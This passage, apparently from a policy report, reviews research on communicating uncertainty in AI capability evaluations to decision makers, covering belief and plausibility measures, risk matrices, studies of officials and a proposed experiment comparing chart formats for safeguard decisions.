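Another approach keeps numbers but shows how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. CSET recommends two measures for AI risks, called belief and plausibility, and explains them with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. The gap between the two figures is due to ignorance and would disappear if the person saw the remaining sides. If asked for a single probability, the person might say 1/3, based on the three sides they saw, and the listener would not learn that half the die was hidden.

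Suppose ten specialists review the evidence on the model that solved 54 of 100 tasks, and the developer gives their views equal weight. Two conclude that the model has reached the threshold, five that it hasn't, and three that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Belief that it has reached the threshold is 20%, from the two who said so. Plausibility is 50%, because it also includes the three who found the evidence inconclusive. Leaving those three out would give two out of seven, or 29%, and hide their uncertainty.

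A regulator who would act at a 10% chance of danger should act here, because even the lower figure is above 10%. If the threshold were 30%, the decision would depend on who has the burden of proof. A developer who must prove the model safe would have to show that plausibility is below 30%, while a regulator who must prove it dangerous would have to show that belief is above 30%.

CSET argues that the words are familiar enough for policymakers to adopt easily. It suggests that they ask how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Those questions would be useful even without any calculation. However, familiar words can mislead, since "20% belief" sounds like an ordinary estimate of the chance. A bar from 20% to 50% would also look like a confidence interval, and readers might take the middle as the best estimate. CSET's summary uses the die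 to explain the two measures but gives no evidence of how well officials understand them.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations already present risks to senior staff in a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and impact. Sutherland and colleagues compared this kind of grid with text. They based their grid on the UK government's National Risk Register, where each likelihood level is about five times the one below it.

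Their second experiment changed the labels for the levels of likelihood and impact. Participants averaged 7.6 correct answers to 18 questions comparing risks when the levels were numbered 1 to 5, and 10.4 when they were numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The numbers 1 to 5 apparently led people to think each step added a fixed amount instead of multiplying the previous level. An AI developer who ranks dangers from 1 to 5 risks the same misunderstanding if level 5 is hundreds of times worse than level 1.

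A standard matrix also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. A danger that evaluators have studied for years can sit in the same square as one they have guessed at. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) reviews several remedies, all of which replace the squares with continuous axes. In one, a box around each risk shows the range of likelihoods and impacts it might have. In another, each risk is a bubble, which is larger when the evidence is weaker. The bubble keeps qualitative confidence separate from the estimate, but a reader could easily mistake a large bubble for a large danger, much as people mistook a wide hurricane cone for a strong storm.

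A checklist determines the size of the bubble. Uncertainty is low only if the assumptions are very reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, and experts broadly agree and understand the phenomenon well enough to predict it accurately. In the original version, uncertainty is high if any one of these conditions fails badly. Most tests of dangerous AI abilities would probably be rated high, because experts disagree about how well the tasks represent real attacks. A rating that is nearly always "high" gives a decision maker little help in judging which result to trust.

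Goerlandt and Reniers note that a later version of the checklist rates uncertainty as high only if the evidence fails on all four points. If an evaluation had good data but no expert agreement, its uncertainty would be rated "high" under the earlier version and "medium" under the later one. Developers who publish such ratings therefore need to publish the rule they used and name the point on which the evidence failed.

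## How officials, executives and experts read uncertainty

Most of the experiments described so far tested students or members of the public, but the people who act on AI evaluations are officials, executives and their technical advisers. Expertise alone does not seem to prevent mistakes, since even published researchers misread ordinary error bars. Studies of officials are few and mostly concern foreign aid and government spending. They suggest that officials notice uncertainty but give it too little weight, and that small changes in presentation can help.

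### Officials and the width of an interval

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices, and by video call. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Senior officials often rely on briefings from people like these.

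Participants first estimated how much a programme such as school meals would raise school enrolment, by spreading probability over a range of possible effects. They then saw a bar chart of two invented study results, with narrow intervals, wide intervals or no intervals, and estimated the effect again in the same way.

A precise result should change a reader's estimate more than an imprecise one. If the reader's earlier belief and the new result both follow bell curves, the reader should move towards the new result by a share of the distance equal to

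weight = V / (V + S²),

where V is the variance of the earlier belief and S is the standard error of the new result. Suppose an official expects a model to solve 44% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the model then scores 54%. On a test of 100 tasks the standard error is also 5 points, so the weight is 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5 and the official should move to 49%. On 400 tasks the standard error is 2.5 points, the weight is 0.8, and the new estimate should be 52%.

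Vivalt and Coville call it "variance neglect" when weights change too little with precision. In one version of their analysis, the difference in weight between narrow and wide intervals was 0.12 smaller than it should have been. That error would shrink the difference in the example from 0.3 to about 0.18. Two other versions gave no statistically clear result, and one of those estimates was in the opposite direction. A separate estimate was more consistent, showing that the typical participant in every group treated the new results as more precise than they were.

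The policymakers showed no clear difference in this bias from researchers, aid staff or a comparison group of online workers. This is some reason to think findings about the public also apply to officials, although the study had only about 80 policymakers and could have missed a moderate difference. The policymakers started out more certain than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

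Participants also shifted their views further towards results that exceeded their expectations than towards results that fell short. An executive who hopes to release a model might respond the same way to a reassuring safety score, but this is a guess.

Interval width did affect decisions about money. In another part of the survey, 308 participants divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. When the intervals for cash transfers were ±5 points instead of ±2, participants gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. Vivalt and Coville roughly estimate that participants would have cut cash transfers by 14.5 points if they had read the wide intervals correctly.

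It is often sensible to withhold money from a programme with uncertain benefits. The same habit could be dangerous with AI results, because an official might hold back on safeguards when the evidence of danger is imprecise. In the running example, the estimate is less precise when the tasks come in families, so the chance that the model has reached the threshold is higher.

In a follow-up experiment, Vivalt and Coville asked online workers how many tokens they would pay to see a study before guessing a programme's effect, and varied how they described the precision of the same studies.

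| Description of the study's precision | Average offer for the most precise study | Average offer for the least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 tokens | 17.4 tokens |
| Equivalent 99% confidence interval | 24.0 tokens | 18.5 tokens |
| Equivalent sample size | 25.9 tokens | 14.6 tokens |
| Ideal offer, given participants' beliefs | 39.8 tokens | 4.9 tokens |

People distinguished good studies from poor ones about twice as well when they saw a sample size, though still far less well than they should have. They also paid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval with the same information. The researchers had excluded the nine in ten workers who failed the screening questions, so these were careful readers.

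Developers should therefore print the number of tasks beside the interval. If the tasks are related, the equivalent number of independent tasks is less misleading. For the 100 tasks in 20 families, that number is 45.

### Doing the arithmetic for officials

In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) tested whether officials respond enough to the size of a programme's effects. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government unit that ran the experiment, reports in *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* that the sample was 192 US federal employees from 22 agencies. Each official read descriptions of six invented programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would support funding each one. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they improved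 the final outcome or only an intermediate step.

The measure was elasticity, the percentage change in an official's valuation for each 1% change in impact. An elasticity of 1 would mean that officials valued a programme with twice the impact twice as highly. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so doubling the impact raised their valuations by only about 26% (2^0.33 ≈ 1.26). A sample of 500 members of the public was less sensitive to impact, with an elasticity of 0.21, so doubling it raised their valuations by about 16%.

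Two simple aids made the officials' valuations more sensitive to impact. Showing two similar programmes side by side instead of one at a time raised elasticity by 0.26. A calculator that converted total cost into annual cost per person raised it by 0.20, although officials could have worked out that figure from the description. Doubling the impact raised valuations by about 51% with the side-by-side display and 44% with the calculator. In the experiment with the public, using both aids together roughly doubled the improvement.

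Preference may explain some of the officials' low sensitivity, since an official may value launching a programme regardless of its exact size, but it would not explain why the calculator changed their answers. Toma and Bell conclude that much of the difficulty lay in turning several facts into one judgement. Before the experiment, high-ranking federal employees had named uncertainty about how to act on evidence as one of the two most common barriers to using it.

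The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, a summary of the research, reports that officials who had made similar assessments in their work were more sensitive to impact, but that experience with evaluation made no difference. An executive who has seen many presentations of test results may therefore be no better at deciding what to do about them.

Toma and Bell measured sensitivity to the size of an effect but did not vary its uncertainty. Their results still support giving officials the exceedance probability, printed beside the action threshold, instead of expecting them to calculate it from an interval. A side-by-side display of a new model and its predecessor might also help if it includes an interval for the difference.

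### Executives' own sense of uncertainty

There is less evidence on company executives. *Managerial Recalibrations*, by Boutros, Graham and Harvey, draws on a multi-year survey of chief financial officers. On average, the officers' confidence intervals for US stock market returns were far too narrow.

When a developer publishes a score alone, readers have to guess how far off it could be. In the temperature experiments, people who saw no interval imagined too wide a range. Financial executives gave too narrow a range in a field they knew well, although they were making forecasts rather than reading a chart. An AI company executive who sees only "54%" could make either mistake. Imagining too narrow a range is more dangerous here because it makes a true score of 60%, the threshold, seem implausible.

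### Words and shading in intelligence analysis

Western intelligence agencies mostly use a fixed list of phrases to tell officials how uncertain their judgements are. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) compared such phrases with two visual codes in a test of 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets.

Participants saw diagrams that linked 12 people to an insurgent group and estimated the chance that each person was a member. In one diagram, each link was labelled with a phrase such as "highly likely", and almost all the phrases came from the British government's list. In the others, the links varied in darkness or thickness, and participants were not told what these differences meant.

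| Format | Sensitivity (1 is perfect) | Average range between the highest and lowest estimates | Same estimate when the item appeared again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.80 | 64 points | 84% of the time |
| Darkness | 0.77 | 56 points | 63% |
| Thickness | 0.72 | 53 points | 54% |

A sensitivity of 0.80 means that when the intended probability rose by 10 points, estimates rose by 8 on average. Words did significantly better than thickness, but darkness was not clearly different from either. The comparison overstates how well the visual codes worked, because the researchers accepted either direction as correct. About a fifth of participants took darker links to mean a lower probability, and would have read a real chart backwards if it had no key.

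The disagreement between readers is more worrying than the averages. With every format, two trained people could give estimates more than 50 percentage points apart for the same item. Participants typically read "remote chance" as 30%, although the British list uses it for probabilities of about 1% to 5%. They also rated it as more probable than "highly unlikely", which is meant to indicate a higher probability. They were reading English as a second language, which may explain part of this, but officials from many countries also read AI results in English.

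An error this large could change a decision. A regulator who acts only when the chance of danger is at least 5% should not act on a 2% chance, but will if the report calls it a "remote chance" and the regulator reads that as 30%. Dhami and colleagues did not test numbers, because agencies have been reluctant to use them. There is little reason to translate a calculated probability into a phrase or a shade.

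### Familiar charts and confident mistakes

Analysts sometimes choose a chart by asking readers which one they like. An experiment published in 2023 shows the risk of this. Researchers gave each of 301 online workers one of four displays of the same US influenza forecasts and asked them to advise imaginary friends on four decisions, such as when a clinic should start its vaccination campaign. The researchers scored the workers' understanding out of 8.

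Average scores were about 6.0 with a bar chart, 5.5 with a tree map (a rectangle divided into areas), 5.3 with a probability curve and 4.6 with a 90% confidence interval. The interval did worst even though disease forecasters use it widely. The bar chart was also the most familiar display overall, which might seem to support using familiar formats.

Within the sample, people who said they were more familiar with their display understood it less well, but were more confident and found it more helpful. Confidence and perceived helpfulness were correlated, and neither was related to understanding. A committee that asks officials which chart they find clearest may learn mainly which one makes them feel confident.

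A third of the participants reported a medical background. After allowing for other differences, they scored 1.7 points lower than the rest. They may have worked too fast because the subject seemed familiar, or careless online workers may have claimed experience they did not have. The second possibility makes this weak evidence about real doctors, but the result gives no reason to assume that knowing the subject makes someone better at reading the chart.

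### When showing uncertainty lowers confidence

Developers may worry that executives will trust a result less, or hesitate to act on it, if a chart shows how uncertain it is. A small hospital study, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), found that showing uncertainty lowered confidence. It tested an AI tool that forecast patients' needs and staff absences for the next 30 days. The 16 participants were four nurses and 12 ward managers or assistant managers who plan shifts.

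Everyone used three versions of the forecast. One showed a line, another added a shaded 95% prediction interval with a short explanation, and the last also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out. The table gives average confidence on a seven-point scale. The other scores run from 0 to 1 and count both missed days and wrongly named days as errors.

| Display | Confidence in decisions | Naming the days that needed action | Naming the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts |
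|---|---|---|---|
| Line only | 5.00 | 0.96 | Not asked |
| Line and shaded interval | 3.94 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Line, interval and past forecasts | 4.44 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The interval lowered confidence by about a point, but participants were almost equally good at finding the days that needed action. Across the three versions, confidence was not significantly related to performance. Confidence partly recovered in the version with past forecasts, but this could be due to chance, or to practice, since everyone saw that version last.

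Participants had trouble reading the interval. To find the most uncertain day, many looked for where the shaded area was highest instead of where it was widest. They did this despite an on-screen explanation that a wider area meant a more uncertain forecast. Readers of an AI forecast with a widening band could make the same mistake.

The study could not show whether uncertainty information improves decisions, because participants could answer every staffing question without it. The screen already flagged the days that required action. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days with uncertain absences. If the task had rewarded that kind of planning, the benefit of showing the interval might have outweighed the loss of confidence.

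Lower confidence is an improvement if readers were too confident before. An official who sees a result of 54% on a chart with a line at 60% may feel nearly certain that the model is below the threshold, when the right level of confidence is 89%, or about 79% if the tasks come in families. Suppose safeguards are called for whenever the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 5%. An official who feels nearly certain would go without them, while one who is 89% sure would add them because an 11% chance remains.

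In the boulder game, people who saw prediction intervals were less sure of winning and judged their chances more accurately. Lowering readers' confidence is a failure only if it moves that confidence further from their real chance of being right. In the hospital study, some of the loss of confidence probably came from confusion, since so many participants misread the shading.

The evidence favours numbers over vague wording for maintaining trust in the source. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (Garro, Wisbar and colleagues, 2026) reports that van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that adding a numerical range to an estimate did not reduce trust, while expressing the uncertainty in words slightly reduced how reliable people thought the number was. So "54%, with a 95% interval of 44% to 64%" is probably safer for a developer's reputation than "54%, although this figure is uncertain",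 and it is also more useful to someone deciding what to do.

### Why chart makers leave uncertainty out

Many chart makers think they should show uncertainty but don't. *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (Hullman, 2019) examined 612 charts from news organisations, statistical agencies and research groups. Of the 449 that invited readers to draw conclusions beyond the data shown, only 14 showed uncertainty visually.

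Hullman surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviewed 13 well-known designers. Nearly half of those surveyed had planned or tried to show uncertainty in a chart during the previous year and then left it out. Of the 85 who gave reasons, 62% did not want to confuse or overwhelm readers, 47% did not have the information, 26% did not know how to calculate the uncertainty, and 17% did not want the data to look questionable. Hullman recruited the survey participants through Twitter, and people who care about uncertainty were probably more likely to reply, so omission may be more common than these answers suggest.

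Practical obstacles did not fully explain why designers left out uncertainty. One interviewee worked with expert statisticians, was free to experiment, and still never showed it. One journalist joked that "we only show it when we want to conclude the opposite". Hullman suggests that designers think of a chart as a clear message that the analysis behind it has already checked, so an error bar looks like an admission that the message might be wrong.

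Hullman argues that leaving uncertainty out of a chart does not make its message clearer. Readers still have to judge whether a difference is large enough to matter, and without an interval each has to guess how much the numbers might vary. Two officials could then draw different conclusions from the same score without realising why.

Garro and colleagues found similar pressures at a workshop with 11 data journalists from seven German-speaking newsrooms. The journalists had little time, often lacked the figures they needed, and rarely knew how readers understood their charts. They mostly decided by intuition whether to include uncertainty. Charts of election polls became crowded when every party had its own shaded band, so some teams left the bands out. One team chose not to draw attention to overlapping ranges because it wanted to show clearly that one party was ahead of another.

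German elections also have a close equivalent of a capability threshold. A party generally needs 5% of the vote to enter the national parliament, and the journalists described using simulations to show whether a party would get there. Suppose 45 of 1,000 people in a poll choose a small party. A chart with a dot at 4.5% and a line at 5% makes the party look excluded. But if we assume a flat prior and count only sampling error, there is about a 26% chance that its true support is 5% or more. Publishing the simulated chance gives readers the number they want without crowding the chart with bands for every party.

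### A company reporting on its own model

Some of these reasons are weak excuses for an AI developer. The company has the result of every task and employs people who can calculate a standard error, so it cannot easily claim to lack data or skills. Fear of confusing readers is also a weaker reason in a report for a safety committee or a regulator than in a newspaper. Time is a more serious constraint, especially when a careful estimate requires repeated runs or new tasks shortly before a release.

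Companies probably want a clear message even more than newsrooms do, because they gain from the content of the message. A bare number suits a company commercially, since an error bar can make its lead over a competitor look doubtful on a chart of general ability, or reach a threshold that the score itself does not on a chart of dangerous ability. A company could also do what the journalist joked about and stress uncertainty only when a score is above the threshold. Committing in advance to show the same interval on every result would make this harder.

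One of Hullman's respondents said that politicians would not accept charts showing uncertainty because other analysts never included it, which made the more careful work look weaker. An AI developer that publishes intervals with its scores could face the same disadvantage if its competitors publish only scores. A shared standard or a regulatory requirement would remove that disadvantage.

Companies also have a reason to be open, because readers know a company is judging its own product. A designer told Hullman about an organisation in a controversial business that had to show error bars and its working because people did not trust it. AI developers are in a similar position when they report that a model is safe to release. They sometimes publish doubts that count against them, as OpenAI did when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

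## How to test a display before decision makers use it

A developer that publishes its uncertainty has to choose a format, and most of the evidence on formats comes from fields other than AI safety. The developer can test a few formats on readers first, but which one does best may depend on what the test measures.

### Four ways to score a display

Researchers usually test a display by measuring how accurately people read it, how good their decisions are, how confident they feel, or how much they like it. *In Pursuit of Error*, by Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, presents a taxonomy of such tests based on 86 user studies published between 1987 and 2018, which made 372 comparisons in total. It classifies each study by six design choices, from the behaviour targeted to the statistical analysis used.

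| What the researchers hoped to improve | Share of comparisons | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36% | Whether readers know what to do with the number |
| Satisfaction | 10% | Whether readers understood the display |
| Confidence | 6.5% | Whether the confidence was justified |
| Decision quality | 3.8% | Why readers chose badly |

Even when researchers asked participants to make a decision, they aimed to improve accuracy about twice as often as decision quality. Only about a quarter of the comparisons included a display without uncertainty. Researchers could use the rest to rank formats, but not to tell whether showing uncertainty helped at all.

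A reader who estimates a probability more accurately can still make a worse decision, because the decision depends only on whether the estimate is above or below the level that justifies acting. Suppose there is an 11% chance that a model has reached the capability threshold, and safeguards are worthwhile if that chance is at least 5%. An official who reads the chance as 25% is off by 14 points but correctly adds the safeguards. An official who reads it as 4% is off by only 7 points but wrongly leaves them out.

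Viewers' confidence in their answers is a poor measure of how well a display works. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, yet only two of the 86 studies distinguished confidence in right answers from confidence in wrong ones. Viewers' preferences can also mislead. The 20-dot bus display produced the most consistent estimates but scored poorly for visual appeal.

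### Judging and deciding

Researchers often ask people to make judgements from a chart and assume that better judgements mean better decisions. Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* by giving two groups the same charts and changing little except the question. One group answered "What is the best option?" and the other answered "What do you choose?"

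Each trial had five options. In a sports scenario, participants could buy one of four players or none. In a humanitarian scenario, a country at war could pay one of four organisations to bring supplies to orphans, or wait for free help. Participants saw the costs and benefits as bars, and the chance of success as a quantile dotplot, a density plot or a simple probability bar. The researchers scored each answer by its expected value, from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best.

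The first experiment, with 300 people, found no clear difference between judging and deciding, possibly because many answers were already perfect. The second, with 301 people and harder choices, found suggestive evidence that people did slightly better when deciding. Those who were judging more often chose to do nothing. In an earlier study of house buying, by contrast, people did worse when choosing a home for themselves than when advising a client.

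This is weak evidence about which task people do better, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and no money depended on the answers. But the conflicting results are a good reason to test a display with the question its readers will face. An adviser may need to judge whether a model has probably reached the threshold, and an executive may need to decide whether to release it.

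### Giving participants enough information

Oral and colleagues deliberately didn't tell participants what would count as a correct choice. Someone who chose a safer organisation to avoid gambling with a poor country's money could therefore score as inaccurate. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers cannot call a choice a mistake unless participants had enough information to work out the best one.

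Participants need to know the possible states of the world, the available actions and the score for each combination. They also need enough information to turn the display into a probability. Suppose researchers show officials a result of 54 out of 100, with a threshold of 60%, and ask whether to add safeguards. Neither answer is wrong unless the researchers have said how each combination is scored. Officials also can't work out the 11% chance that the true rate is above the threshold without knowing which rates were plausible before the test, because an earlier model's results could change that chance to 22% or 1%.

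Participants can't work out the probability that the true value lies in a given range from a confidence interval alone. Hullman's *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone* suggests asking them what would happen if someone repeated the study. But a regulator needs the probability that the true value exceeds a threshold, so an experiment for regulators should instead give participants a prior from which to work out that probability.

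Hullman, Kale and Hartline checked 46 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and 25 scored answers by a different rule from the one used to reward participants. Experiments on uncertainty charts may do better. For example, the road-salting and power-cut games both gave participants the costs.

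Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that if an experiment leaves goals open, researchers cannot tell whether a participant misread a chart or had a different aim. They also argue that people do not bring their real goals into an experiment, in response to the concern that stated costs may seem artificial because officials have goals of their own. Researchers could interview officials about what they value and set the costs accordingly. An experiment without stated costs can still show that a display changes people's choices, but not whether the choices are better or worse.

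### Comparing readers with an ideal reader

Once the best choice is defined, researchers can calculate the most a display could help. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares real participants with an ideal reader who makes perfect use of the available information. The ideal reader's average score without the display is the baseline, and the average score with it is the benchmark. The difference between the two is the value of the information.

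Suppose half the models in an experiment solve 50 of 100 tasks and half solve 54, so the chances that their true success rates are at least 60% are 2% and 11%, respectively. Safeguards cost $1 million per model and prevent $20 million of harm if the model's true rate is that high. An ideal reader who hasn't seen a model's score knows only that the average chance is 6.5%. Going without safeguards would cost $1.3 million on average, so this reader always adds them, at a cost of $1 million.

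With the display, the ideal reader adds safeguards for models that scored 54 but not for models that scored 50. Going without safeguards for the models that scored 50 costs $0.4 million on average. The average cost across both groups is $0.7 million, so the information is worth $0.3 million per decision.

| Reader | Correct choices | Average cost | Share of the information's value gained |
|---|---|---|---|
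| Ideal reader without the display | 50% | $1.00 million | 0% |
| Always right at 54, right half the time at 50 | 75% | $0.85 million | 50% |
| Always right at 50, right half the time at 54 | 75% | $1.00 million | 0% |
| Ideal reader with the display | 100% | $0.70 million | 100% |

The two readers in the middle make the same number of mistakes, so a test that only counted correct choices would give them the same score, even though one gains half the value of the information and the other gains nothing.

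The method can also help explain bad decisions. Suppose a reader puts the chance at 10% for every model that scored 50 and at 30% for every model that scored 54. Both estimates are above the 5% action threshold, so this reader always adds safeguards and gains nothing. But the reader can tell the two results apart, and someone who knew what the estimates really meant could use them to make ideal decisions. Wu and colleagues call this an optimisation loss. When readers can't tell the results apart, they call it a belief loss. Printing the probability might fix an optimisation loss, but a belief loss needs a clearer display.

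Wu and colleagues applied the method to the bus experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people using 50-dot plots eventually made decisions worth 97% of the best possible payoff. But someone who ignored the display and always chose the best fixed arrival time would still have earned 92%, 90% or 96% of the maximum, depending on the scenario. Perfect use of the display would have added only about 4 to 28 cents to a participant's total pay.

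Their reanalysis also changed the ranking. Averaged over all 40 trials, sentences giving a single probability came first out of ten displays, while the 50-dot plot came fourth in two scenarios and eighth in the third. Wu and colleagues used a different statistical model and could not exactly reproduce the original payoffs, so their ranking may not be right. But the case for using dotplots in decisions is weaker than the original result suggested.

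They also reanalysed the fantasy sports game, in which the best display for estimates was not the best for decisions. Participants' decisions came fairly close to the benchmark, and their probability estimates, though poor, still contained much of the information in the charts. People seem to have understood the charts but had trouble with the probability question, which asked how often one team would outscore another instead of how likely the team was to win. The wording of the question may therefore explain part of the difference between the results for estimates and decisions.

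### When a finding carries over to another setting

Kale (2025), in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, criticises two common ways of generalising from visualisation experiments. Some researchers assume that a chart people read well in one setting will work in any other. Others describe one setting in detail and leave readers to guess where else the findings apply. Kale proposes comparing settings by who makes the decision, what actions are available, how much each outcome matters, and whether the person providing the information shares the reader's interests.

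The bus experiment differs from an AI release decision in all of these ways. A passenger decides alone, chooses a time, risks a few wasted minutes, and uses an app whose maker has no obvious reason to mislead. An AI result may pass from an analyst to an advisory group and then to the company's leadership. Leadership can delay the release or ask for more tests, and a mistake could be catastrophic.

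A information provider's interests matter most when a regulator relies on a company's own chart. Kale gives the example of internet providers, which report on broadband access to their regulators and can benefit from charts that make unfair coverage hard to detect. An AI developer could similarly choose an error bar that stops just short of a threshold. An experiment in which a neutral researcher provides every chart would not show whether readers notice such a choice.

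Kale's argument is conceptual, and Kale does not measure how often findings fail to carry over to other settings. The bus data offer the argument some support. In Wu's reanalysis, the cumulative curve ranked sixth, fifth and second in three scenarios that differed only in their payoffs, though chance could explain some of the change in rank. Misreadings of a chart probably carry over better than rankings of displays, since researchers and professional grid operators made them too.

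### An experiment with AI results

No controlled experiment among research preprints posted since mid-2024 appears to have shown AI evaluation results to executives or regulators and measured their decisions. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, lists the risk that users will misunderstand its visual display of scores, and gives testing the display on the intended users as a remedy. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI results, has a developer report which sources of uncertainty it considered and which it left out, but complete reporting doesn't guarantee that an official will understand the result.

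An experiment could compare four displays: the score alone, a 95% interval, a 20-dot plot, and a sentence giving the exceedance probability. Barrett and colleagues recommend pictures over text for executives where possible, but sentences did best in the bus reanalysis, so the test should include both. Every display would also state the number of tasks solved, the number attempted, and the 60% threshold. An ideal reader could then get the same information from each, so any difference in results would come from how people read them.

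Each participant would use one display to make ten decisions. The models would solve 51, 54, 57, 60 or 63 of 100 tasks, and each score would appear twice. Without safeguards, a model at or above the threshold would cause $10 million of harm. For each score, the safeguards would cost $0.5 million in one decision and $2 million in the other, so the action threshold would be 5% or 20%.

| Score out of 100 | Chance of having reached 60% | Average harm without safeguards | Best choice if safeguards cost $0.5 million | Best choice if they cost $2 million |
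|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3% | $0.3 million | Go without | Go without |
| 54 | 11% | $1.1 million | Add | Go without |
| 57 | 26% | $2.6 million | Add | Add |
| 60 | 49% | $4.9 million | Add | Add |
| 63 | 72% | $7.2 million | Add | Add |

The instructions would explain the costs, state that every true rate was equally plausible before testing, and say that the five scores are equally common. Participants would not learn the outcomes until the end, because regulators rarely find out a model's true rate.

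The main outcome would be the average expected cost of a participant's decisions, and any bonus should depend on the same figure. Always adding safeguards would cost $1.25 million per decision, and ideal decisions would cost $0.97 million, so the information is worth $0.28 million. A participant who used the common shortcut of adding safeguards whenever the 95% interval reaches the threshold would gain none of this, because all five intervals reach it. Another common shortcut, adding safeguards only when the score itself is at least 60, would do slightly worse, at $1.30 million.

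After the ten decisions, participants would see the five results again and estimate the chance that each model had reached the threshold. Asking earlier might influence their decisions. The estimates would help show whether bad decisions came from misreading the display or from misusing what it showed. Researchers could also record participants' confidence and preferences, but shouldn't use them to choose the best display.

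Wu and colleagues suggest choosing a sample size relative to the value of the information. A reasonable target is to detect a difference of a quarter of that value, or $70,000 per decision. If people got about half of the closest decisions wrong but only 2% of the clearest ones, and their errors were independent, the standard deviation of their average costs would be about $240,000. Some people are consistently cautious or bold, so $280,000 is a safer assumption until a pilot study provides a better estimate.

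The number of participants needed for each display is then

n = 2 × (0.28 / 0.07)² × (2.39 + 0.84)² ≈ 335,

or about 1,340 in total. The 2.39 limits the overall chance of a false positive to 5% when researchers compare the interval with each of the other three displays. The 0.84 gives each comparison an 80% chance of detecting a $70,000 difference.

The ranking would apply most directly to one person using a neutral analyst's chart with these costs. Later versions of the test could follow Kale's argument by telling participants that the chart came from the developer, or by letting small groups discuss the chart before deciding.

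### Senior officials and their stand-ins

Few people decide whether to release advanced AI models, and those who do have little time for experiments. They may also worry that a record of their mistakes would embarrass them or their employer. A bonus of a few dollars is unlikely to motivate them, and some officials may not be allowed to accept it.

Officials do sometimes take part in research. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, and Toma and Bell recruited 192 US federal employees for their experiment. Companies and regulators could make the test more worthwhile for staff by including it in training and keeping the results anonymous.

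A practical plan would be to test all four displays on stand-ins, then test only the interval and the best alternative on officials. About 126 officials would be enough to detect the same $70,000 difference if each used both displays in random order and their costs with the two displays had a correlation of 0.5. With 40 officials, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 44% of the information's value.

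The best stand-ins for decision makers are probably the technical staff who brief executives and the mid-level officials who advise regulators, since they already handle evaluation results. Testing with members of the public can reveal confusing labels and common misreadings. None of these groups can show how a senior person would act with a valuable product at stake, under pressure from colleagues, or after an adviser had explained the chart.

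A newer problem with online panels is that AI agents may answer in place of people. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on a survey meant for people. An agent that could calculate the exceedance probability from "54 of 100" would do equally well with every display, so enough agents in the sample would hide differences between the displays. Supervised sessions or participants recruited through employers would reduce this risk.

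A developer without time for a large experiment can show a draft chart to a few intended readers and, without mentioning uncertainty, ask them to explain it. If the chart misled 36% of readers, as the bracket on the temperature forecasts did, the chance that at least one of eight would misread it is 1 − 0.64⁸, or 97%. Eight readers are too few to rank displays, but enough to catch a misreading that common before the chart reaches a release committee.
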